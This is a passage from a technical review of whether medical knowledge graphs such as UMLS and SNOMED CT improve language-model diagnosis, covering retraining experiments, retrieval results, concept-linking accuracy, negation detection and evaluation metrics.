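Zeng and colleagues retrained QA-GNN and a related system, GreaseLM, on MedQA to see whether such choices affect accuracy. For each answer option, both systems build a small graph of the concepts in the question and the option, plus the concepts that connect them. A graph neural network processes this graph, a language model processes the text, and together they score the option. QA-GNN combines the two at the end, while GreaseLM mixes them at several layers.

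The researchers trained each system on seven graphs, three times per graph with different random seeds. Four graphs came from different UMLS releases and two from subsets of one release. The seventh contained only the two placeholder concepts that the programs use when linking fails. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Graph | QA-GNN | GreaseLM |
|---|---|---|
| Six graphs from UMLS | 37.5–38.7% | 37.7–39.3% |
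| Nearly empty graph | 37.4% | 36.7% |

For QA-GNN, the best graph beat the nearly empty one by 1.3 points, about 17 of the 1,273 test questions, and the worst beat it by 0.1. On MedQA's development questions, the nearly empty graph scored 38.9% and the 2020 release 38.8%. GreaseLM scored 1.0 to 2.6 points lower without a real graph, so the graph probably helps. But its highest score, 39.3%, is the average of three runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

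These effects are small, but so are the gains that made the two systems well known. QA-GNN beat the same language model without a graph by 0.8 points, and GreaseLM beat QA-GNN by 0.5. Switching from one UMLS graph to another changed QA-GNN's score by up to 1.2 points.

### How little of the graph reached the answer

One likely reason for these results is that very little of the graph could influence the answer. In the files that QA-GNN's developers published, the linker found no concept in 58.8% of the answer options, against 3.3% of the questions. Without a concept for the option, the program can't draw a path from the question to that answer. It inserts serine, an amino acid, as a placeholder if the question has no concept, and ethanol if the option has none. None of the reviewed papers discloses this, and Zeng and colleagues found it only by reading the code. QA-GNN scored 37.4% with these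 placeholders, 38.0% with a random concept as the placeholder, and 37.9% with no retrieval.

A more permissive linker improves coverage but creates another problem. Zeng and colleagues manually checked every concept that two linkers, MetaMap and scispaCy, assigned to the 40 answer options of ten MedQA questions. They labelled a link generic if the option expressed the concept but the concept was clinically uninformative.

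| Linker | Links | Correct | Generic | Wrong | Options with a correct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 180 | 64 (35.6%) | 45 (25.0%) | 71 (39.4%) | 40 of 40 |
| scispaCy | 122 | 57 (46.7%) | 23 (18.9%) | 42 (34.4%) | 36 of 40 |

MetaMap found a correct concept for every option, but it also returned nearly twice as many generic or wrong concepts as correct ones. For the questions themselves, which averaged 117 words, it returned about 116 concepts each. These figures don't carry over to clinical notes, because the sample was only ten questions and the answer options were short, which gives a linker little context.

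Each wrong link also pulls its neighbours into the graph. In full UMLS, the concepts in an average MedQA question and its options led to 46,871 others within two hops. Keeping only paths from the question to an answer option reduced the number to 537. QA-GNN and GreaseLM use much smaller graphs, but they still have to cut most of them to 200 concepts, and on average only about 1.5 concepts from the answer option remain.

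Finding useful paths through the graph is harder for a diagnostic summary than for an exam question. With an exam question, the program can look for paths that end at one of the listed answers, but a progress note has no such list, so the program has to search outwards from the note in every direction.

Zeng and colleagues ask in their title whether researchers are done with adding UMLS to language models, and answer "maybe not", because nobody has tested it under conditions that would reveal its contribution. That is a fair conclusion from the 25 studies, but it leaves two explanations for the small gains. The linking and retrieval may be at fault, in which case better programs should produce larger gains. Or the models may already have learned the facts. Then even perfect retrieval wouldn't help much, and the gains should shrink as models improve.

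### What capable models already know

*On the role of the UMLS in supporting diagnosis generation* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested what GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 know of UMLS and whether supplying it helps them. Both models are old, so the scores are out of date. GPT-3.5 did better than Llama 2 at completing a one-hop UMLS path from a given concept, but its F-score was only 10.9%. The models were then asked for diagnoses from consumer health questions and daily care notes, with and without UMLS paths in the prompt. The paths helped both models on both tasks, but the largest improvement was 4%, on a score that uses SapBERT to compare meanings.

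The two results seem inconsistent, because if GPT-3.5 knew so little of UMLS and UMLS mattered for diagnosis, the paths should have helped more. But completing a UMLS path is probably a poor test of medical knowledge, because a typical concept has hundreds of neighbours and a doctor who had to guess which ones UMLS records would also miss most of them. The 4% is uncertain too, since Afshar and colleagues found that ROUGE and the SapBERT score agreed only weakly with human judgement. They themselves conclude that UMLS does improve diagnosis generation but needs tailoring to the task.

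An older test found a similarly slight benefit. In *Integrating UMLS Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering*, Yang, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2023) added UMLS definitions and up to 25 relations per concept to GPT-3.5's prompt. In a blind comparison of answers to 20 consumer questions, physicians rated the UMLS version more factual on eight, the plain version more factual on six, and the two equal on six.

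For recent models, the most direct comparison is Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. Both work for the company that makes the graph database they used, so they had a commercial interest in a positive result. They gave four OpenAI models MedQA questions in three conditions: alone, with simple retrieval of facts from PrimeKG, and with an agent that wrote its own graph queries and corrected those that failed.

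| Model | Alone | Simple retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

None of the differences is significant. With only 150 to 200 questions, the test could have missed a gain of two or three points, but not a large one. In a pilot on eight questions, the graph had appeared to help the weakest model by 25 points and hurt the strongest by 12.5, but this pattern disappeared in the full test.

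Bad retrieval is an unlikely explanation, because 82% of the agent's queries returned something and the returned facts could be correct and relevant. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ran the same program on a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which could not have been in any model's training data. The models scored 21–23% without the graph, about the same as guessing, and 99–100% with it.

They wrote those questions from the graph, so the answer was always there to find, and a score near 100% shows mainly that the program works. It also doesn't show that the facts need to be in a graph. In another test, the new facts existed only in a text document, and pasting the relevant passage into the prompt also scored 100%. The graph saved money, because the model had to extract each fact only once. (In the PCOS experiment too, guideline text did nearly as well as the graph.)

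Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that real new facts were easier to guess than they had expected. They asked models about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training, and the models alone got about 84% right. Drug names follow rules, so a model can infer, for example, that a drug ending in "-penem" is an antibiotic.

This matters for diagnostic summaries because the facts a model can't have learned are mostly about the patient, and those are already in the note. A public graph adds textbook facts, so a hospital's local protocols or a guideline published last month would be better candidates for retrieval.

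*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval of text passages rather than graph paths, but on a much larger scale, and its latest version includes GPT-5.4. On 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks, ordinary retrieval raised accuracy by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.2 for GPT-4o, but lowered it by 2.6 for GPT-5.4. On 1,278 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points. Better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages increased Llama 3.1 8B's gain on the benchmarks to 6.6 points, but GPT-5.4 still scored a point lower with retrieval than without it.

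Medical experts judged only 21.8% of the retrieved passages relevant. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the program retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the small Llama used them in its answer. Retrieval also made answers less complete. When the program failed to retrieve evidence for an essential fact, the small Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. A list of graph paths could similarly distract a model from a diagnosis it would otherwise have included in its summary.

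Ranjan and colleagues, whose SNOMED CT experiment had the model judge each answer to a multiple-choice question separately, also tested GPT-5.5 this way, first giving it a chain of reasoning from a knowledge graph. The chains come with the MedReason questions, whose makers derived them from the questions and their correct answers, so they should have been very helpful. GPT-5.5 judged 87.8% of the answers correctly on its own, 92.9% with the chains, and 92.0% when it instead wrote out its own reasoning first. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 84.3%, 90.6% and 91.1%. So a model can get about the same benefit from thinking the question through as from a graph-based explanation. The chains helped more when GPT-5.5 could not answer "unknown", raising its score from 88.9% to 95.6%, but Ranjan and colleagues give no matching figure for the model's own reasoning.

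*GraphDx* (2026) describes a system for step-by-step diagnosis and includes a control that most studies lack. In one version, Llama 3.3 made up the graph summary from the conversation instead of reading it from the real graph. The diagnostic score was 7.51 without a summary, 8.00 with the invented one and 8.39 with the real one. More than half of the gain came without facts from the graph, perhaps because writing a structured summary makes the model organise what it knows. The rest may come from the graph itself, although the two versions also differed in how they weighed the evidence.

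### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning

If models already know the facts, their mistakes must come from somewhere else. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports tests of 11 models on seven tasks. Physicians who audited the errors traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. For example, it would be a temporal error to list a pneumonia as active when, according to the note, it cleared up two years ago, and a causal error to blame a patient's kidney failure on a drug they started afterwards.

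A general graph cannot correct the first mistake and can do little about the second, because it contains no dates for any patient. Even if it corrected every other kind of error, it would remove at most 28–36% of the remaining hallucinations.

Two other results from the same research support the same conclusion. Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. General models also hallucinated less than models specialised in medicine, with a median of 76.6% of responses free of hallucination, compared with 51.3% for the medical models. If missing medical facts were the main problem, one would expect medical training to help. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the general models included some of the strongest available, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and probably differed from the medical ones in much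 more than training data.

General models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini also score higher on medical questions that mainly test knowledge than on those that mainly test reasoning, according to *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025).

Small models still lack some facts. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorts 34,532 wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to MedQA questions. In 34.5% of them, the facts were right but the logic was wrong. In another 31.0%, the model made a mistake in a long answer to a question it usually got right. Factual errors accounted for 21.5%, and the rest were unclear. Another language model assigned the labels for facts and logic, and its agreement was poor (a κ of 0.30). Two human experts reached only 0.61, so they also disagreed often about whether a mistake was one of knowledge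 or reasoning.

That disagreement weakens the sceptics' argument a little, because a graph might help with some errors of reasoning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of reasoning by 17 models. The most common errors were stopping the search after one finding that seemed to explain the case, settling on a diagnosis too early, and holding on to a first impression. Invented information was rare.

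A model that settles too early on heart failure has learned that pneumonia also causes breathlessness but failed to consider it. A list of other diseases that the graph links to the patient's findings could prompt it to do so, as the path from blood to sepsis did for ChatGPT in the DR.KNOWS experiments. However, the expansion round in *LogosKG* also gave models a list of linked diseases, and on real notes they picked too many. A simpler remedy is to ask the model what else could explain the findings, and any claim that a graph widens the search should be tested against this approach.

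### The newer models' wrong answers

The retraining experiment is weaker evidence against graphs than it first appears. It used QA-GNN and GreaseLM, which date from 2021 and 2022 and score below 40% on an exam where GPT-5.2 scores above 90%. They process the graph through a separate neural network, whereas a current model would read the paths as text. Zeng and colleagues also tested them on exam questions, while DR.KNOWS produced its gains on progress notes, although with models nearly as old.

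The same researchers therefore ran a second test on ten more recent models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, with UMLS evidence in the prompt. They looked only at questions a model had answered wrongly without the evidence and measured how many it then got right. In a small trial with step-by-step reasoning, the largest Gemma 4 model corrected 47.1% of its wrong answers when given paths with definitions and semantic types, 29.4% with bare paths, and 17.6% with a loose set of relations. GPT-OSS 20B did best with the bare paths (54.5%) and worst with the loose relations (9.1%).

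The format of the evidence made a big difference, and the best format varied by model and question set. This supports Zeng and colleagues' view that earlier studies, which mostly used only names and relations, did not test UMLS at its best. The percentages are shaky because each probably depends on a handful of questions. They match counts of 8, 5 and 3 out of 17 for Gemma 4, and 6 and 1 out of 11 for GPT-OSS.

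The measure also leaves out every right answer that the evidence turned into a wrong one, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model answers a share a of all questions correctly. The evidence corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

A stronger model has fewer wrong answers for the retrieved evidence to correct and more right answers for it to spoil. If the evidence corrects 30% of the wrong answers, a model that gets 60% right gains 12 points, and the evidence would have to spoil 20% of the right answers to cancel that gain. A model that gets 90% right gains only 3 points, and spoiling about 3.3% of the right answers cancels them. This probably partly explains why GPT-5.4 lost accuracy with retrieval while the small Llama gained.

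Some of the corrections would also have happened without UMLS. Zeng and colleagues ran the models with a setting that makes answers vary between attempts, so a model asked the same question again will sometimes get it right by luck. They don't report a second attempt without the evidence, which would have shown how often this happens.

*Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) is better evidence against the sceptics, because it reports accuracy over all questions. Adding a relevant part of UMLS to the prompt of an unchanged LLaMA model raised its accuracy on two sets of biomedical questions, by 6.25% on PubMedQA and 6.67% on BioASQ. These are relative gains, so a 6.25% gain would take a model from 64% to 68%. A graph can evidently help some open models on some questions, but LLaMA is well behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't contradict the pattern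 of shrinking gains.

### A graph as a way to check an answer

A hospital might want a graph even if it never made a model more accurate, because doctors could use its paths to check each diagnosis. However, citing a source does not make an answer verifiable, because the source may be irrelevant. Kim and colleagues found that only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant. Even after they improved retrieval, 36.3% of the passages that the small Llama cited for the *JAMA* cases were irrelevant. They recommend checking whether each cited passage supports the answer, which takes some of a doctor's time.

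It can also be hard to tell whether evidence from an ontology influenced the model's answer. In the experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 corrected 59 uncertain answers after it received a plausible SNOMED CT entry, but it mentioned the entry in its reasoning for only 14 of them. In one question, the model had to identify the untrue statement about the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, and it had been unsure about the option "Gram positive", which refers to a laboratory stain. The program retrieved the entry for "Gram-positive diplococcus", and GPT-5.5 cited it in its explanation and judged the option as the answer key did. But a diplococcus is a pair of round bacteria, and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis are rods, so a doctor who looked up the entry would find it correct but learn nothing about tuberculosis.

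## Matching the words of a note to the right medical concepts

GPT-5.5 received the entry about round bacteria because a program had matched "Gram positive" to the wrong SNOMED CT concept. Any system that uses a general medical graph can make this kind of mistake, because it has to match words to concepts before it can follow links between them. DR.KNOWS starts its paths from the concepts in the note, and the filter in *LogosKG* measures how far each diagnosis is from them. Graphs of diagnostic criteria depend much less on this matching. In DiReCT, a language model compares passages of the note with written criteria, so no program has to assign codes to the passages.

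Poor linking could therefore be one reason why general graphs have helped so little.

### How linkers work

Suppose the note about the invented woman with influenza also contains the line "SOB for three days, denies chest pain, mother had pulmonary embolism". A doctor would understand that the woman is short of breath ("SOB"), that she has no chest pain, and that her mother once had a clot in the lung.

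QuickUMLS treats linking as a dictionary search that tolerates small differences in spelling. It takes every run of up to about five words, cuts it into overlapping groups of three characters, and compares these with the groups in the names that UMLS lists:

similarity = groups in both names / groups in either name

"Myocardial infarct" has 16 three-character groups. "Myocardial infarction" has those 16 plus three more, so the similarity is 16/19, or 0.84, which is above the usual threshold of 0.7. "Heart attack" shares no groups with either, and QuickUMLS can match it only because UMLS lists it as another name for the same concept. "SOB" has just one group, so it needs an exact entry. For the invented line, QuickUMLS would probably return shortness of breath, chest pain and pulmonary embolism, without indicating that only the first is true of the woman.

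MetaMap, from the National Library of Medicine, and cTAKES, which began at the Mayo Clinic, analyse the grammar first. cTAKES splits the text into sentences, labels each word's part of speech, groups the words into phrases, and looks the phrases up in a dictionary. MetaMap also generates variants of each phrase, such as synonyms and expanded abbreviations, and scores the UMLS names that contain them. Both should find the same three concepts. cTAKES can also apply rules that mark the chest pain as denied and the embolism as a relative's. MetaMap originally did not detect negation, according to *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing*.

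SapBERT, which DR.KNOWS uses to represent concepts, can also link phrases to them. According to Chang and Sung, its developers took PubMedBERT, a model trained on medical articles, and trained it further on UMLS synonyms. To link a phrase, a program computes its vector and finds the names in the graph with the nearest vectors. This can match "SOB" to "dyspnoea", the medical term for breathlessness, although the two have almost no letters in common. But if SapBERT receives only the phrase "chest pain", it produces the same vector whether the patient has the pain or denies it. It also needs another program to pick out the phrases.

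A language model can read the whole sentence and either write SNOMED CT codes from memory or choose from candidates found by a search program. Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea took the second approach in *A Two-Stage Pipeline for Linking Clinical Notes to SNOMED CT*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, to copy out the note with tags around the medical phrases. A search program then finds the ten nearest SNOMED CT concepts for each phrase, and another fine-tuned copy of Mistral chooses one, using the surrounding text and the section of the note.

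Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, built a program that chooses between the meanings of an abbreviation. They collected sentences from hospital notes for each meaning, and the program picked the meaning whose sentences were most similar to the new sentence. It was right 96.1% of the time on one public test but only 64.5% on another, which had more than 380 different abbreviations. The hospital notes contained no examples for 59 of these abbreviations.

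### Accuracy on hospital discharge notes

The largest public test of linking on real clinical notes is the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge. SNOMED International recruited six annotators with clinical backgrounds, who linked phrases in 272 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to concepts for findings, procedures and body structures. Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025), in *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*, report 74,808 links to 6,624 concepts. The annotators had about 217,000 concepts to choose from, so a linker trained on these notes sees no examples of most concepts.

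The challenge scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), counted in characters:

IoU = characters linked to the concept by both program and annotators / characters linked to it by either

If the annotators linked "CT head" to a type of scan and the program linked only "CT", the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The final score is the average over all concepts, so a concept that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs hundreds of times.

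The first competition ended in March 2024. A dictionary-based program called KIRI won with 0.420, just ahead of a system built on BERT, an older type of language model, at 0.419. The Mistral system came third with 0.378, and the median entry scored 0.257. Agreement among the annotators was about 0.85, which the organisers treat as the highest score a program could reach. They judged that none of the entries was ready for clinical decision support.

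SNOMED International reopened the challenge as a permanent benchmark in March 2026. By then it had corrected about 4.5% of the annotations and prepared a new hidden test of 20 notes, according to *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026). On 18 October 2026, the leading system, described in *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026), had a score of 0.539. The organisers' own entry, which follows KIRI's approach, scored 0.458 on the new test, so the gain from better methods is closer to 0.08 than to the 0.12 difference between the winning scores of 2024 and 2026.

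SNO-PI first collects as many plausible phrases as it can. SapBERT then suggests ten concepts for each phrase, and a group of seven language models chooses one or none. Songsiritat measured the losses at each stage on 68 notes kept out of training. The correct concept was among SapBERT's ten suggestions for 97% of phrases if the concept had occurred in the training notes, and for 77% if it had not. After the final choice, the system had correctly linked about 86% of the phrases whose concepts had occurred in training and 69% of the others. Choosing among the suggestions is now the main weakness, since a perfect choice would raise the benchmark score by about 0.30 and perfect retrieval would add only another 0.06.

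These percentages show how often a program enters the graph at the right place better than the benchmark score does. The benchmark score is low partly for reasons that matter little for diagnosis. A program that labels a staghorn calculus (a large, branching kidney stone) as an ordinary kidney stone scores zero, although a search would start very close to the right concept. Some annotators linked every "pcp" in a note and others linked none, so a program also loses points when its output doesn't match an annotator's habits.

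Scores also vary with the type of text. Tang and colleagues' linker achieved a best F-score of 78.8% on disorders in clinical notes and 47.0% on disorders in research abstracts.

### Codes that language models invent

The available tests do not show that larger models do better. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave the challenge notes to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even when the prompt marked the phrases to link, Opus chose the right code for only 45% of them, Sonnet for 39% and GPT-5.2 for 30%. When the models had no list of candidates, 11–19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT. The share was 19–55% when each distinct code was counted once.

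Invented codes were most common for short laboratory abbreviations such as "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, the laboratory vocabulary, instead of SNOMED CT. One of its codes for "MCV" was the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

A program can catch these mistakes by checking whether each code is in SNOMED CT. Real codes with the wrong meaning are harder to detect. Almost half of the real codes Opus assigned to the marked phrases did not match the reference.

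When the models had to choose from five retrieved concepts, invented codes almost disappeared. The effect on accuracy is hard to interpret, because Opus's F-score fell from 61% to 23% while its IoU rose from 9% to 15%. The retrieval was also weak because it searched only official full names, not synonyms, and an abbreviation is unlikely to resemble the full name of a laboratory test. By contrast, SNO-PI's index includes synonyms and labels from the training notes.

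Born and colleagues work with a company that sells a competing linker, and they used its software to add to the reference annotations. They acknowledge that this favours their own system. Newer models have since replaced all three they tested, so the percentages are probably out of date. The remedy of making the model choose from a good list of real concepts applies to any model.

### Concepts that are correct but not true of the patient

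A linker can get a perfect score in the SNOMED CT challenge and still mislead a diagnostic program. To keep the task simple, the organisers did not ask annotators to record whether a finding was present, absent or in the past. Davidson and colleagues discuss a note with the phrase "Family History of cancer—lung and liver". The correct link for "liver" is the concept for a malignant liver tumour, although the note does not say that the patient has one.

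Only a small proportion of findings in SNOMED CT have separate concepts for presence and absence. For the rest, a program has to store the absence as a label next to the concept.

Linking a laboratory result to a concept can also lose the result's value. Songsiritat explains that under the challenge's rules, "hgb" links to a concept for measuring haemoglobin. This link is correct, but the concept is the same whether the result is normal or dangerously low. If a linker treats creatinine the same way, the woman with influenza gets a concept for a creatinine test, but the graph omits the rise that points to her kidney injury.

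NegEx, the oldest widely used program for detecting negated findings, looks for trigger phrases. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* describes its three lists of these phrases. Phrases in the first list, such as "no signs of", negate a finding that comes after them, and phrases in the second, such as "unlikely", negate one that comes before. The third list contains phrases that look like negations but are not. For instance, "no increase in the effusion" means that the patient has an effusion.

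The program also has to determine how far a negation extends. In the invented line, "denies" applies only to chest pain. If a rule extended the negation to the end of the sentence, the program would also mark the embolism as denied. That would keep the embolism out of the woman's diagnoses, but for the wrong reason, and the same rule would remove the cough from "denies chest pain, has cough".

ConText extends the rules to conditions that are hypothetical, historical or experienced by someone else, according to *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish*.

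Later papers give conflicting figures for NegEx's accuracy. Its first evaluation used 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries at one medical centre, according to *Negation's Not Solved*. *Automation of a problem list* reports a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 77.8%, but other accounts swap the two numbers. If 77.8% is the sensitivity, NegEx missed more than one in five denied findings, and each of those could become a false starting point in the graph.

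Newer programs sort findings into more categories. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, used a standard set of hospital notes, i2b2 2010, with six labels:

| Label | Example | Number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Low oxygen overnight | 8,622 |
| Absent | No evidence of diarrhoea | 2,594 |
| Possible | Stroke, probably caused by a clot from an artery | 652 |
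| Hypothetical | Painkiller to take if pain occurs | 445 |
| Conditional | Breathless after one flight of stairs | 148 |
| Someone else's | Mother had a heart attack in her fifties | 131 |

Kocaman and colleagues' best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, reached 96.2% accuracy, and GPT-4o reached 90.1%. In a note with 50 findings, that would mean about two wrong labels for the Llama model and five for GPT-4o. The researchers work for a company that sells this software. They also had to replace the medical terms in the notes before sending them to GPT-4o, which may have lowered its score.

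High overall accuracy can hide failures in the rare categories. About 1% of the findings concern someone other than the patient, so a program that attributed every relative's disease to the patient would lose only about one percentage point. The six labels also do not separate current conditions from past ones, so the score does not show whether a program would recognise that a pneumonia cleared up two years ago.

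Separate tests confirm that family history is difficult to extract. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* reports average F-scores of 99% for diabetes and 96% for heart failure, but only 80% for family history of cancer. For hypertension, the pipeline scored 98% when the disease was present and 86% when it was absent. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* also found that language models did well on diabetes and obesity but worse on family history.

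The labels are useful only if later steps use them. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, built a graph of each patient's record in which every fact has one of seven labels, including "historical" and "family history". The system retrieves only current facts for questions about the patient's current state, and resolved ones for questions about the past. On 362 questions about MIMIC-IV patients, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher than that of ordinary text retrieval. Storing the labels without using them to choose facts did not improve overall accuracy.

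Stinard designed both the system and the questions. An audit found that 56% of the automatically generated reference answers were defective. Eight reference answers attributed a relative's disease to the patient, the mistake the test was meant to detect.

### From a linking error to a wrong diagnosis

For the woman with influenza, a linking error can either add a false diagnosis or remove a true one. Suppose the linker finds her mother's pulmonary embolism but doesn't account for the word "mother". With DR.KNOWS, the prompt could then contain the self-loop "pulmonary embolism, self, pulmonary embolism". The model also has the note as input, so it can still reject the suggestion. A graph filter has no such check and would keep the embolism because it is zero hops from a linked concept.

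Suppose the model correctly infers acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine. If the linker missed "creatinine", or recorded only that someone measured it, the filter may find no link and delete the correct diagnosis.

A rough calculation shows how these losses combine. For a path to reach the model, the linker has to find the right concept, the graph has to contain a suitable relation, and the ranking step has to select the path. If the steps are independent, then

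chance of success = linking × relation coverage × ranking

Popescu and colleagues' system found phrases with an F-score of 0.724 and chose the right concept for 89.1% of the phrases in the reference. If the F-score is treated as a success rate, the combined rate is 0.724 × 0.891, or about 0.65. SNO-PI's figures for familiar and unfamiliar concepts average about 0.84 when weighted by how often each kind occurs. The other two rates in the table, 0.8 for relation coverage and 0.6 for ranking, are illustrative assumptions.

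| Linker | Linking rate | Path succeeds, one finding | Path succeeds, three findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral system | 0.65 | 31% | 53% |
| SNO-PI | 0.84 | 40% | 58% |
| Perfect linker | 1.00 | 48% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the note contains three findings, any one of which could lead to the diagnosis, and that the ranking step then has a single 60% chance of selecting the path. A missed finding matters much less in that case because another can take its place, and even a perfect linker would be only seven points better than the Mistral system. Linking errors therefore do the most damage to diagnoses that rest on a single finding, such as a kidney injury visible only in the creatinine. The benefit of having three findings would be smaller if a linker missed several for the same reason, for example because it handles all laboratory abbreviations badly.

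The more findings a note contains, the more likely it is that one of them starts a false path. An average ProbSum note has about 16 concepts. If the proportions in the i2b2 notes held there, about five of the 16 would be absent, uncertain, hypothetical, conditional or about someone else. If a program labeled each of these five correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.95⁵, so about 23% of notes would have a false starting point. A program that didn't label them would have about five false starting points per note. Not all of these would lead to a false diagnosis, since the ranking step or the model may reject the path, but DR.KNOWS did start from "drug allergy" for a patient with no known drug allergies.

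Of the developers of these systems, only Tang and colleagues examined how the errors affected a diagnosis, and their system did better than the calculation might suggest. They translated the German notes of 846 patients into English, linked them to SNOMED CT, and trained a program to sort the patients into those without heart failure and those with one of three subtypes of the disease. With the linked concepts alone, the program's F-score was 63.7%, compared with 63.8% for a German medical language model fine-tuned on the notes themselves. Adding other data from the patients' records raised both scores to 65.3%.

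So replacing the text with imperfect concepts made the results almost no worse in this comparison. The program had learned from patients with known diagnoses and could weigh many concepts at once, so no single wrong link decided the result. A wrong link can do more harm in a graph search that starts from a few concepts. The comparison was also with an older kind of language model, and a current one would probably make better use of the full text.

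The program recognised only 25% of the patients with mildly reduced ejection fraction. That subtype depends on a measured percentage, which the concept "ejection fraction" does not include.

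## Measuring whether a diagnosis is supported

Better concept linking helps patients only if the final list contains fewer unsupported diagnoses or fewer omissions. Most studies of grounding report how closely a model's list agrees with a reference list, without counting either kind of error.

### Agreement with the reference list

Suppose the woman with influenza also has a haemoglobin of 8.5 g/dL, which is low enough to count as anaemia, but her doctor leaves it out of that day's plan. Suppose too that the doctor adds bacterial pneumonia to the plan as a precaution, although her chest X-ray is clear and no test has found bacteria. The reference list now has five diagnoses: influenza, acute kidney injury, atrial fibrillation, hypertension and bacterial pneumonia. Two models each return three diagnoses:

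| Model's list | Concept F-score | ROUGE-L F-score | Diagnoses the findings do not justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, acute kidney injury, anaemia | 50% | 57% | 0 |
| Influenza, acute kidney injury, bacterial pneumonia | 75% | 80% | 1 |

The second list scores higher on both metrics because it repeats the doctor's precaution. The anaemia counts as an error, although a blood test establishes it. ROUGE-L also depends on order, so reversing the three diagnoses in the second list lowers its score from 80% to 40%.

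Real diagnosis lists show a similar gap between agreement with a reference list and plausibility. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, had ChatGPT write 768 diagnoses from 186 ProbSum notes, and medical reviewers judged 583 of them (76%) plausible. In the DR.KNOWS experiments, when ChatGPT worked from ProbSum notes without graph paths, only about 20% of the concepts it proposed were on the reference list. A diagnosis can be plausible without being supported, and linking errors explain part of the difference, but clinicians evidently consider many diagnoses plausible that are scored as wrong.

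In the same ratings, omissions seem to be more common than implausible diagnoses. Of the 619 items the reviewers accepted as diagnoses, only 36 were implausible, or about one for every five notes. But only about 15% of the lists left nothing out, as in the DR.KNOWS evaluation.

Croxford and colleagues then tested whether ten automatic metrics could replace the reviewers. They combined the ratings for plausibility, specificity and omissions into one score per note and calculated its rank correlation with each metric. A correlation of 1 means that the score and the metric rank the notes in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

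| Metric | What it compares with the reference list | Rank correlation with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| SapBERT score | Similarity of meaning, learned from UMLS names | 0.185 |
| UMLS Scorer | Similarity of position in the UMLS graph | 0.137 |
| ROUGE-L | Words in the same order | 0.113 |
| Concept F-score | Concept identifiers | 0.060 |
| clinicalBLEURT | A score from a model fine-tuned on clinical notes | −0.176 |

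All of these correlations are weak. With 186 notes, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.14 in either direction, and no metric was significantly better than ROUGE-L. The concept F-score, which provides the best evidence for DR.KNOWS, had almost no correlation with the reviewers' judgement.

The metrics can still be useful for comparing two systems, because random errors on single notes largely cancel out when scores are averaged over hundreds of notes. Averaging does not remove consistent errors, such as the concept F-score's bias toward official UMLS names.

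### Allowing for clinical inference

A clinician or a language model can instead compare each diagnosis directly with the note. The result then depends on what counts as support. *AgenticSum* (2026) does not allow the judge to rely on clinical knowledge or plausible inference. The rubric in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) treats any diagnosis absent from the input as a hallucination. Under either rule, diagnosing the woman with acute kidney injury would count as an error unless the note named it, even though her creatinine has more than doubled. The many correct ProbSum diagnoses that the input does not name would also count as errors.

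Differences like this help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies.

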